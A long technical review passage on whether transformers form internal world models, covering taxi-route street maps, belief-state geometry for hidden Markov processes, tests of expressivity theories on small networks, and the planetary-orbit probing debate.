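Overlap between the directions that represent intersections makes mistakes easier. The angle between an intersection's direction and that of its closest neighbour averages 48 degrees, with a cosine of about 0.67. If the network writes the true position with a strength of 430, a typical value early in a ride, the closest neighbour also registers at about 290, leaving the true position a lead of 140. If the strength drops to 244, the lead shrinks to about 80. Random activity in the same dimensions can then push a wrong intersection to the top, and the network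 treats turns that are legal at that intersection as legal at the true one. Beckmann and colleagues call this a slip.

Most errors are harmless because intersections with the same set of legal turns tend to be represented by similar directions, so a network that mistakes one for another still makes a legal turn. It can then recover the true position from earlier tokens.

Illegal turns occur mostly in situations that the training data almost never contained. Origins and destinations in the map-drawing test are typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The signal for the true position weakens sharply once a route has run for at least 60 moves and has at least 20 left. Such states make up only 0.1 per cent of ordinary states but 5.4 per cent of those in the test, where they produce 57 per cent of the departures from the street network.

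Beckmann and colleagues sorted 1,681 illegal turns by the activations just before each turn. In 53 per cent, a wrong intersection was the most active. In another 24 per cent, the correct intersection was the most active, but other active intersections still promoted an illegal turn. In 16 per cent, a signal to give up and stop was also active. When the researchers cleared everything except the true position from the relevant dimensions, the probability of illegal turns fell by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the group. Some improvement is unsurprising because the edit supplies the correct location, but correcting the location would not have helped nearly as much if the later layers had contained a map with impossible streets.

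### The pairs that failed

The compression test seemed to show that the network doesn't recognise when two routes lead to the same place. Beckmann and colleagues checked this directly for 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146 pairs, both routes decoded to the same, correct intersection.

The two vectors can still differ in other ways, and the network can also look back at the different turns that led there. A further experiment makes these differences a less likely explanation. It used the same 60 pairs of 12-move routes throughout and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 with destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 0.17 with destinations at least 61 moves away, although both routes in a pair still decoded to the right intersection in almost every case. The failures arise later, when the long continuations take the taxi into the situations where its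 position signal weakens.

The scoring magnifies these failures. For the farthest destinations, a continuation typically has 85 moves, so 30 continuations contain about 2,550. If the network were inconsistent on one move in 1,400, independently, only about one pair in six would pass. A low score therefore shows that there is an inconsistency somewhere in the continuations, but it is poor evidence about the point where the two routes meet.

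A high compression score can also mislead, because a network can predict identical continuations for two routes even when those continuations are wrong. Early in the training of a smaller network, Beckmann and colleagues measured a score of 0.40 when only 1.8 per cent of its rides stayed on the streets.

### What theory allowed

Expressivity theory explains little about these results. The Myhill–Nerode theorem defines the states of a street network, but it places no limit on which neural networks can track them. Vafa and colleagues state that they did not set out to study what transformers can do in theory.

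The most relevant positive result is the two-layer shortcut of Liu and colleagues for movement along a line with two ends. It extends to a rectangular grid because east-west moves change one coordinate and north-south moves change the other, so two copies of the shortcut can run side by side. In Manhattan the coordinates don't separate like this, since whether a taxi can go north depends on exactly where it is. Liu and colleagues leave open which other systems have shortcuts whose depth is independent of the number of states, so their result for grids doesn't cover an irregular street map.

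In a city with blocks of equal size, every legal move north shifts the taxi by the same amount, even if many streets are missing or one-way, so a network could find the position by counting the moves in each direction. Manhattan's blocks vary in length, and the eight direction labels describe a street's bearing only roughly, so there the counts give an approximate position at best.

The doubling construction of Liu and colleagues covers any map, and seven doublings are enough for 100 moves. But the length of its vectors grows in proportion to the number of states, and the number of neurons in its feed-forward layers grows with the square of that number. Ignoring constant factors, a map with 4,580 intersections would need thousands of entries per vector and about 21 million neurons per layer. The taxi network is much smaller, but this doesn't prove that it cannot track its position, because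 a different method may need fewer entries and neurons.

No negative bound applies either, because the map is fixed and the rides have fewer than 100 turns. In 2024, theory gave no basis for predicting whether the model would have a coherent map, and the discovery of the map in 2026 did not contradict any theorem.

The network works by updating a running estimate of its position. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the position information from all earlier tokens on rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of decoding the current intersection fell from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Accuracy was 60 per cent when they kept that information at only the most recent earlier token, 92 per cent when they kept it at the last six, and 99 per cent when they kept it at the last twenty. Removing the directions for the past moves instead made almost no difference.

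The network's depth limits how it can compute this estimate. The position is readable at layer 18, but the test rides average about 50 moves, so the network cannot work forward from the origin at one move per layer. Some layers must cover several moves at once, or the network must get part of the position from other cues, such as counts of moves.

### What remains of the case against the map

Vafa and colleagues define recovery by what a network generates. By that definition, the random-walk network has not recovered Manhattan, because about 8.5 per cent of its rides between random pairs still leave the street network. Nothing in its activations changes this, including an accurate map in layer 18.

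Their verdict also holds up well for the networks trained on shortest paths. Using the method of averages, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections in these two networks. A trained probe read the position in one of them correctly 92 per cent of the time, but teleporting the taxi along the averaged directions worked in only 27 per cent of trials, against 4 per cent without an edit. These networks have a rough map at best. They are also closer to what a company would get by training on real journeys, which rarely resemble random walks.

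The diagnosis of slips has not accounted for every failure either. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct position throughout each ride, the share of rides that stayed on the streets rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success with adversarial detours rose only from 63 to 72 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The added signal may have been too weak in some states, or some remaining errors may have other causes.

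Vafa and colleagues also wanted to learn the structure of an unfamiliar domain from a network trained on sequences. The internal map is of limited help with that, because Beckmann and colleagues' method can't extract it without the true street map. To compute the average for an intersection, they had to know which rides were passing through it, and they needed the street map for that.

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) found a similar split between activations and output in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, where they trained a language model to write plans for tasks such as stacking blocks. In some versions of the model, linear probes on the activations could separate valid actions from invalid ones, but the output probabilities could not. As with the taxis, training on random walks generally gave better results than training on optimal plans.

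Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding long rides with distant destinations to the training data, which would also test their diagnosis. If the network already represents the streets correctly and only its position signal fails, a modest number of these rides should remove most of the illegal turns, even in parts of the city the new rides don't visit. If the network improves only on the streets in the new rides, its map was less complete than the probes suggest.

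## Hidden Markov processes: predicting the shape of a representation from the architecture

In the earlier cases, researchers found a board, a map or a set of reachable places inside a network, and theory showed at most that such a representation was possible. For networks trained on hidden Markov processes, theory predicts the representation itself, including where each point falls when it is plotted. It also predicts a different plot after a single attention layer, because of the limits on what one such layer can compute.

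### Three hidden states

A hidden Markov process produces symbols that depend on a state an observer never sees. At each step it moves to a new state or stays in the current one, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then emits a symbol. A common test case, Mess3, has states 1, 2 and 3 and emits the letters A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter that matches its new state (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

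An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can never be certain of the state. The best the observer can do is keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. Before the first letter, the belief is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the first letter is A, it becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Suppose the next letter is B. The observer first allows for the move. State 1 now has probability 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725, and the other two have 0.11375 each. The observer then multiplies these by the probability of a B in each state, which gives 0.0579, 0.0967 and 0.0085. Dividing by their sum gives the new belief, (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). In symbols, the update is

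new η = η*T* / (sum of the entries of η*T*)

where η is the old belief written as a row, and the entry of the matrix *T* in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* and emitting the letter just seen.

Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Observing an A maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted triangle near corner 1, where state 1 has a probability of at least 37 per cent. B and C do the same at the other corners. After one letter, the belief lies in one of three small triangles, which partly overlap. After two letters, it lies in one of nine smaller ones, and so on. In the long run, the set of possible beliefs consists of three distorted copies of itself, which makes it a fractal. This set is the belief-state geometry of the process, and we can calculate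 it before training a network.

### The triangle inside a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with one attention head per layer and 64 entries per vector, to predict the next letter in strings of up to ten letters, without ever giving it the states. They then ran it on every possible string, calculated the exact belief for each, and used linear regression to map the final residual stream to the three probabilities. The mapped points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of one or two percentage points.

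The researchers checked whether a map from 64 numbers to a flat picture was flexible enough to draw the fractal from any set of vectors. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When they kept the fractal but randomly reassigned its points to strings, the fitted map sent every vector to the centre of the triangle. The fractal was also missing early in training and became sharper as the network's predictions improved.

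### Is a belief more than a prediction?

One could object that any good predictor of Mess3 has to contain these probabilities in some form. With the numbers above, the probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and B and C depend on states 2 and 3 in the same way. The belief state is a rescaled version of the correct next-letter probabilities, so this world model is not "emergent" in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

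Shai and colleagues reply that in other processes, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next token. One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. After "01", the observer knows that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next bit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases, the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the bit after "010" must be 0 and the bit after "100" must be 1. A predictor that had not kept the two beliefs distinct would predict this later bit less accurately.

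That argument is conclusive for a recurrent network, which carries forward only its current state. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication is much less obvious for a transformer, which can look back at earlier tokens. They therefore tested a process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the two was 1. It has 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer represented these states well, but the joined vectors from all the layers did. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched the true distances with an *R*² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

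These two figures add little to the regression, since any map that fits the beliefs well will also reproduce the distances between them. The fit is also less impressive than the one for Mess3. Four layers supply 256 numbers per string, and at most 512 strings of ten bits are consistent with RRXOR, so a linear map has a lot of freedom to fit the beliefs. But a transformer built by hand solves RRXOR perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear code, so finding one in a trained network is informative.

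Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of which they designed. On held-out positions, linear probes decoded the belief states with a peak *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, probes decoded the belief states more accurately from the activations than from the true next-letter probabilities or their logarithms. This advantage was largest where next-letter probabilities leave most of the belief undetermined, and it was zero for Mess3, as expected.

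The researchers also replaced the beliefs encoded at the last ten positions, and the model's predictions shifted to fit the new belief. Inserting a random belief didn't have this effect. But high probe scores were partly to be expected, because in three of the four example processes, activations from strings of independent random letters also scored surprisingly well. The largest model typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that sees the last three to five letters.

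### Several processes at once, and ordinary text

When several processes run side by side, their numbers of possible hidden states multiply. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five processes into a single stream of 432 different tokens. A belief about every combination of hidden states varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs, one for each process, need only 10. In the trained network, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. The earlier objection still applies, because each belief in these processes corresponds one-to-one with a next-token prediction.

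*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) used two processes that react to each other's output. Probes recovered the beliefs about each process with an *R*² of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one process moved the network's predictions about 98 per cent of the way to the calculated ones, although this kind of edit did not work for every process tested.

Evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model with a hidden variable that moved around a ring of eight states, then trained a network with 110 million parameters on the resulting text. A probe for the belief reached an *R*² of 0.49 on this network, and 0.41 on one trained on text where the variable jumped between the same eight states at random. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the current state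 in recent words, and little from knowing which state tends to follow which.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for belief-like triangles and tetrahedra without knowing what the hidden states might be. In five of the 13 candidates, position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Only one of those five also responded to steering more strongly than the control groups did, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

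### What one attention layer can add up

An exact update is sequential, since the effect of a B depends on the belief before it. The first attention layer instead adds up contributions from all positions in parallel, and each contribution depends only on the token at its position and an attention weight. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a belief would look like if a network had to calculate it this way. The observer starts from the belief π held before any letters and adds one correction per letter, each calculated as if that letter were the only one seen:

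constrained belief = π + sum over *n* of [ P(current state | letter *n* places back) − π ]

For Mess3, these corrections have a simple form. Let *x* be the probability of moving to each of the other states. A state with probability *p* has probability (1 − 2*x*)*p* + *x*(1 − *p*) after one move, which is 1 − 3*x* times as far from 1/3 as *p* was. A letter *n* places back therefore contributes

(1 − 3*x*)ⁿ × *c*

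where *c* is the correction that the same letter would bring if it had only just appeared. The first factor depends only on distance and the second only on the letter. An attention head multiplies weights by value vectors, so it can produce this sum if its weights shrink by a factor of 1 − 3*x* with each step back and its value vectors for A, B and C point towards the three corners.

The constrained beliefs differ from the exact ones, as these calculations show for *x* = 0.15 and a matching letter in 60 per cent of cases:

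| Letters seen | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| A, B | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) |
| A, A, A, A, A | (0.815, 0.093, 0.093) | (0.896, 0.052, 0.052) |

In the constrained version, a new A always adds the same correction, however many came before it. The result may not be a valid probability. For example, in the process that Shai and colleagues used in 2024, the letters A and B give state 3 a value of −0.145. Over all strings, the constrained beliefs form their own fractal, which the feed-forward network then has to transform into the fractal of the exact beliefs.

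### One head or two

Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on many versions of Mess3 and examined the vectors between the attention and feed-forward network. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the beliefs, so the method could not impose the expected shape. The constrained fractal appeared after attention, and the exact one appeared after the feed-forward network. The match was closest when the probability of a matching letter was between 0.2 and 0.6, and gradually worsened outside that range.

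The individual parts of the computation also matched the prediction. With *x* = 0.15, attention weights fell by a factor of about 0.55 per step, almost regardless of the letters. Value vectors for the same letter were parallel, and they were shorter where the attention weights were larger, as the formula requires. However, the token vectors at the first two positions pointed opposite to the predicted direction, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

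Piotrowski and colleagues derived the formula to explain a fractal they had already seen after attention, so that shape was not strictly a prediction, and the formula's consequences for large *x* are a better test. If *x* is above 1/3, the process leaves its state so often that an A now makes state 1 less likely than average one step later. The factor 1 − 3*x* is then negative, so the contributions must alternate in sign with distance. Softmax weights are never negative, so one head cannot produce the sum. Two heads with opposite value vectors can, if one covers the even distances and the other the odd ones. At *x* = 0.5, networks with one head formed the wrong shape and predicted worse than networks with two heads, which formed the right shape and split the distances in this way.

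Here a limit on what a layer can compute led to a prediction about particular weights and activations in a network of known size. The experiment could have refuted it, for example if the attention weights had depended on the letters or if one head had been enough at *x* = 0.5. The circuit bounds don't yield predictions this specific. They do apply to computing exact beliefs, since tracking five cups is the special case where each symbol reveals the shuffle. But they concern strings of unlimited length, and on short strings a small transformer can come very close to the ideal observer. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a small transformer's uncertainty differed from the exact value by an average of 0.000075 bits on strings of up to 20 symbols.

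The prediction also assumed that training would find the additive version of the Bayesian update, which no theorem guarantees. A network can learn a coarser update instead. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026), the attention weights were again fixed by position, but the belief after attention took only three values, while the exact belief takes five. It recorded which way the evidence pointed but not how much evidence there was.

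The additive formula fails completely for RRXOR because a single earlier bit carries no information about the current hidden state, so every correction except the one for the latest bit is zero. A network that followed the formula would get no information from earlier bits, yet the beliefs that Shai and colleagues decoded from all four layers depend on combinations of those bits.

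## Structures that theory permits and training does not find

Most of the theorems so far concern whether suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with what small transformers and pretrained language models learned.

### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

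Altabaa and colleagues called a task "easy" for a theory if the theory's idealised model can do it at every input length, and "hard" otherwise. Where a theory made no prediction about a task, they proved one. The 19 tasks include finding the majority bit, adding binary numbers, matching brackets and searching graphs. For each task, they trained four-layer transformers on up to 65,536 examples, using a single input size per run, from 8 to 256. They counted a task as learned if at least one run scored 90 per cent or more at size 256, where a score of zero usually means guessing.

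| Theory | How it models a transformer | What it leaves out | "Easy" predictions that came true | "Hard" predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free languages | Each attention head picks one earlier position | Averaging over many positions | 6 of 8 | 9 of 11 |
| AC0 | Each head picks one position anywhere in the input | Averaging over many positions | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
| TC0 | Threshold circuits, which can simulate real attention | Limits that transformers have and these circuits lack | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
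| C-RASP | Each head counts the earlier positions that have some property | Looking up a position by its content | 6 of 7 | 10 of 12 |
| Massively parallel computation | Positions exchange messages in rounds | Limits on what one position can compute | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| BAPO (bounded attention prefix oracle) | Wherever the input is cut, the later part receives a few bits and a few tokens from the earlier part | Depth, and limits on what one position can compute | 7 of 13 | 5 of 6 |
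| Sensitivity | The more input bits can change the answer, the harder the task is to learn | Everything except yes-or-no functions of random bits | 5 of 8 | 1 of 1 |

Across the seven theories, 34 of 40 "hard" predictions were correct, but only 47 of 83 "easy" ones were. Part of this gap arises because the networks failed on 11 of the 19 tasks. Predicting "hard" every time would have been right on those 11 tasks, one more than either TC0 or massively parallel computation predicted correctly.

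A prediction that a task will be hard for transformers comes true if no suitable weights exist or if training fails to find them, while a prediction that it will be easy comes true only if such weights exist and training finds them. Showing that a task is in TC0 is even weaker support for an "easy" prediction, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on what transformers can compute and so doesn't show that suitable weights exist.

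All six wrong "hard" predictions concern three tasks, and each points to something the theory leaves out. Analyses based on star-free languages, AC0 and BAPO wrongly predicted that finding the majority bit would be hard, because their models can't average over the whole input as softmax attention can. The other errors concern looking up a symbol by its position or by its content.

A theory can correctly predict that a task will be hard, but for the wrong reason. In one task, the network reads a list of edges and then must say whether a particular edge was in it. Criteria based on star-free languages and C-RASP correctly predicted failure. But when Altabaa and colleagues put the question before the list and labelled every edge during training, the same kind of network learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87 per cent. The network was therefore capable of the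 lookup from the start, though the experiment doesn't show which of the two changes helped it learn.

### Parity

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Parity is in TC0, and for any fixed number of bits *n*, a transformer needs only one attention head to compute it. The head attends equally to every position, so it outputs the share of ones, *k*/*n*. A feed-forward network with about *n* neurons can then compute a zigzag function of that share that is high when *k* is odd and low when *k* is even.

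The transformers in the experiment had 1,024 neurons in each feed-forward layer, but they did not learn parity even for eight-bit strings. There are only 256 such strings, and each appeared about 2,000 times in every run. In the five runs with the most data, accuracy on the training examples was between 49.7 and 59.1 per cent, so the networks had not even memorised the 256 answers.

Parity lies outside the star-free languages, AC0 and C-RASP, so the transformer models these classes describe cannot compute it at every length. That limit can't explain why a network of this size fails on eight bits. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) instead attributes the difficulty to how strongly the answer depends on each bit.

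The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits whose change would flip the answer, averaged over all inputs:

average sensitivity = average over *x* of the number of *i* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with bit *i* flipped)

Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity's average sensitivity is *n*. Flipping a single bit changes the majority only when the vote is close, so majority's average sensitivity grows like the square root of *n*. With 256 bits, the average sensitivity is 256 for parity and about 13 for majority.

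Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer whose output is this sensitive to its input must also be sensitive to its weights. The solutions for parity are therefore sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error steeply. Neighbouring peaks and troughs of the zigzag are 1/*n* apart, so a small change in the weights that shifts the computed share by 1/*n* (0.125 for eight bits, 0.004 for 256) makes every answer wrong. Training changes the weights in steps of limited size and is unlikely to settle in such a minimum. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on increasingly long inputs, the minimum became sharper for parity but changed little for majority.

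This account fits the failure better than a limit on expressivity does, but it describes what happens as inputs get longer, and with eight bits the minimum in the loss is still fairly wide. It probably also matters that any seven of the eight bits together give no information about the parity, so a network that has learned to combine only some of the bits scores no better than one that has learned nothing.

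Intermediate answers remove both problems. Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) that the minima are far less sharp when the network writes out its steps. Each step then depends on only two bits, the running parity and the next input. Labels alone can also help. Li, Guo and Andreas trained networks to predict the order after every shuffle, and the networks learned to compute parity in the process.

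Sensitivity doesn't explain every failure. It wrongly predicts that networks can learn to find two bits at positions named in the input and compute their parity. The parity of two bits at fixed positions counts as learned, even though at most one run in 25 succeeded at sizes of 64 and above.

Recurrent networks have the same problem. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained them to steer a hidden system with finitely many states, rewarding them only if the system ended in an accepted state. With full supervision, the same kind of network could track the state perfectly. But when it learned from rewards, a probe failed to recover the state in 86 of 103 systems in which no input merges two states. The wrap-around lift is such a system, but the ordinary lift isn't, because "up" takes both floor 1 and floor 2 to floor 2. Where states never merge, a difference between two histories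 persists until another input cancels it, much as flipping one bit always changes the parity.

### Counting programs and longer inputs

C-RASP gave the best predictions overall. It is a small programming language whose programs can be translated into transformers. Its only way to move information between positions is to count:

*C*(*i*) = the number of positions *j* ≤ *i* at which *B* is true

where *B* is a property such as "this symbol is an opening bracket". A program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position and marks every position where the closing ones are ahead. The string is balanced if the two totals are equal at the end and the number of marked positions is zero. In "())(" the totals are equal, but the third position is marked. In the transformer, a head that attends equally to all positions so far computes each count as a share of those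 positions, which is enough to compare two counts.

This program contains nothing that depends on the length of the string, so a network that learned it from short strings should also handle long ones. Huang and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea in 2025, as Altabaa and colleagues recount. Their theorem concerns an ideal learner that picks the least complex transformer that fits all inputs up to some length. If a version of C-RASP suited to the network's positional encoding can solve a problem, this learner generalises to longer inputs. Real training does not search for the least complex transformer, so the theorem gives a reason to expect length generalisation but does not guarantee it.

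To test the prediction, Altabaa and colleagues trained networks on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three network sizes, each with nine ways of encoding positions. C-RASP correctly predicted the results for 13 of 16 tasks, star-free languages for 10, and the other four theories for 8 each. One success was the balanced-bracket task, though only one of the 27 configurations solved it, and only in one run of five. That configuration used no positional encoding, like the C-RASP program. The encoding mattered for other tasks too, and no single encoding worked for all of them.

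C-RASP fails most clearly on the *k*-hop task, in which the network repeatedly jumps from a letter to the one just after its last earlier occurrence. A C-RASP program cannot make even one such hop, because it can count earlier occurrences of a letter but cannot pick out the latest. Transformers learned to make one hop, and five of the 27 configurations still did so at size 256. The mechanism behind a single hop, called an induction head, is one of the best documented in real transformers, and interpretability researchers have found it in language models of many sizes.

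Altabaa and colleagues proved a bound on how much C-RASP loses by leaving out lookup by content. To find one of 2ᵐ stored items by its key, a softmax attention head needs a vector with *m* + 2 entries, whereas a C-RASP program needs a number of counts that grows at least as fast as 2ᵐ/*m*. For about a million items, that is 22 entries against roughly 50,000 counts, ignoring constant factors.

Altabaa and colleagues' trained networks failed at two or three hops, as C-RASP predicts. But Sanford and colleagues' four-layer networks followed up to four hops, so the number of layers can't be the cause of the failure. Altabaa and colleagues trained for only 2,048 steps in every run, which may be too few for this task.

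None of the theories predicted well which tasks the language models would solve. Altabaa and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off where the model had it. At size 128, only two of 17 tasks counted as solved. Predicting "hard" every time would therefore have been right for 15 tasks, while the best theory, again C-RASP, was right for 12. The language models failed to find the majority bit, which the small networks had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks.

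### Planets without gravity

The most debated case of a missing structure involves planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer that predicts orbits almost perfectly, then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. They invented the inductive-bias probe for this test, which examines how a network learns new tasks instead of reading its activations.

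The three-floor lift shows how the method works. A researcher randomly labels each floor 0 or 1, then fine-tunes the network (trains it further) on a few logs, each with the label of its final floor. A network that learns in terms of floors should then give the same label to any two new logs that end on the same floor. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to logs that end on different floors. The probe produces a score for each of these two behaviours, where 1 is perfect.

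On a line of five positions, a transformer's top predictions were always legal, but it scored only 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the same measures. On Othello, training on games gave a transformer no advantage. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer fine-tuned in the same way scored 0.71 and 0.84.

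Vafa and colleagues found that when networks trained on Othello learned a new task, they tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves only requires a network to distinguish boards that allow different next moves. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the edits that changed Othello-GPT's moves by changing its internal board, unless a network can use a board for one task and not rely on it when learning another.

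For the orbits, they simulated 10 million sequences of planets circling a sun, each with 1,000 observations. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an *R*² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

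where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers ran a symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the outputs. It found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded the correct law every time.

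The network had little need to compute forces for this task. The simulated planets do not affect one another, so each moves on an ellipse. Kepler described such orbits before Newton explained them, and a network can likewise predict them without representing gravity. A small planet's mass also has almost no effect on its orbit, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. A network could therefore predict orbits perfectly without encoding the mass needed to calculate the force, which may explain part of the failure across solar systems.

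### Two replies

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, gave the network exact coordinates instead of bins, and added noise to past positions during training so that it would learn to correct its own errors. They then varied how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the shape of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With only two, the *R*² was about 0.9 for the ellipse and 0.999 for the force.

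Two positions cannot determine an ellipse by shape alone, but they are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δ*t*² × acceleration

and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that sees only two positions needs the acceleration to predict well. The same equation makes the high score less impressive, because anyone can rearrange it to get the force from the network's inputs and output. An accurate network of this kind holds the force in nearly linear form almost by necessity.

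Liu and colleagues also used an easier world, in which every planet orbits the same star. The network with a context of two positions never had to learn how the force depends on mass, so it recovered the values of the force around one star, not the general law. Networks with longer contexts made smaller errors, so training for accuracy alone would favour the Keplerian model. The researchers chose a context of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations.

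In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) blame the fine-tuning instead. They repeated the orbit experiment and tested each method on 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in training:

| How they read out the force | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the network, with its weights left unchanged | 0.91 |
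| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Sun masses varied in the original training data, but every sun in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. Fine-tuning drastically changed the deeper layers and weakened the neurons that had encoded speed and distance, so the inductive-bias probe may have damaged what it was meant to measure.

Fine-tuning can also overstate what a network had already learned. For a network that predicted supernova explosions badly, a linear probe got the energy wrong by 140 per cent on average, but the fine-tuned network was off by only 18 per cent. Most of that improvement must have come from the fine-tuning.

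The replies disagree about what the original network contains. Liu and colleagues argue that it couldn't have computed distances, because a linear probe on its coordinate tokens recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86. But they probed the token vectors before the first layer, while Internò and colleagues found their best probe deep inside the network. The network must compute the current position somewhere, since it predicts the next one almost perfectly.

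A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.83, close to the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found with long contexts. So a network trained to predict orbits probably encodes something that varies roughly with the force, and perhaps nothing more exact. Neither reply tests whether editing the encoded force changes the predicted orbit. The original finding also still holds in a narrower form, since the network did not apply Newton's law when given a few forces to learn from.

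### Training for a better state

If ordinary training doesn't favour a compact state, researchers can reward one directly. Teoh and colleagues did this for the taxi networks with next-latent prediction. A small extra network takes the transformer's last-layer vector at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the last-layer vector at the next position. Training also adjusts the transformer's own weights to make this prediction possible. The extra network is no longer needed after training.

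Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction become exact, each vector is a belief state, meaning it contains everything in the past that matters for the future. The vector gives the probabilities of the next token. For each possible token, the extra network gives the next vector, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on. The first vector therefore determines the probabilities of every possible future, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

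The theorem describes a perfect result, and the taxi networks' compression score of 0.71 is well below it. The method does not change the architecture, so every expressivity bound still applies, and the method can only change which of the permitted solutions training finds.

The choice of training data can have a larger effect. Emami and colleagues trained their block-stacking planners by fine-tuning the open language model Gemma-2-9B on optimal plans, random walks, or random walks that never revisit a state. For each plan, they checked whether the model gave every legal next action a higher probability than every illegal one.

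| Training data | Goals reached, 3 to 5 blocks | Plans where all legal actions rank first | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Plans with only legal actions, 6 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 97% | 80% | 0% | 72% |
| Random walks without returns | 99% | 36% | 53% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | 100% | 9% | 59% | 64% |

The low ranking scores are weak evidence of a poor world model. A perfect imitator of optimal plans would also score badly, because it would give almost no probability to legal actions that don't help. The linear probes for legal actions don't depend on how much probability the model gives each action, and they were almost perfect after all three kinds of training.

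But Emami and colleagues could read only part of the state from the activations. Their probes showed whether the robot arm was empty, but did not reliably show which block was on which. This is surprising, because taking one block off another is legal only if the first is on top of the second. The model may compute whether one block is on another only when a proposed action names the two. Most pairs of blocks are not stacked, so the probe's training data was imbalanced, which may also explain the result.

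Better rankings did not lead to better planning on larger problems. Training on random walks gave the best rankings, but with six blocks the model reached none of its goals. Most of its plans still contained only legal actions. The walks it trained on had at most five steps and were not aimed at any goal.

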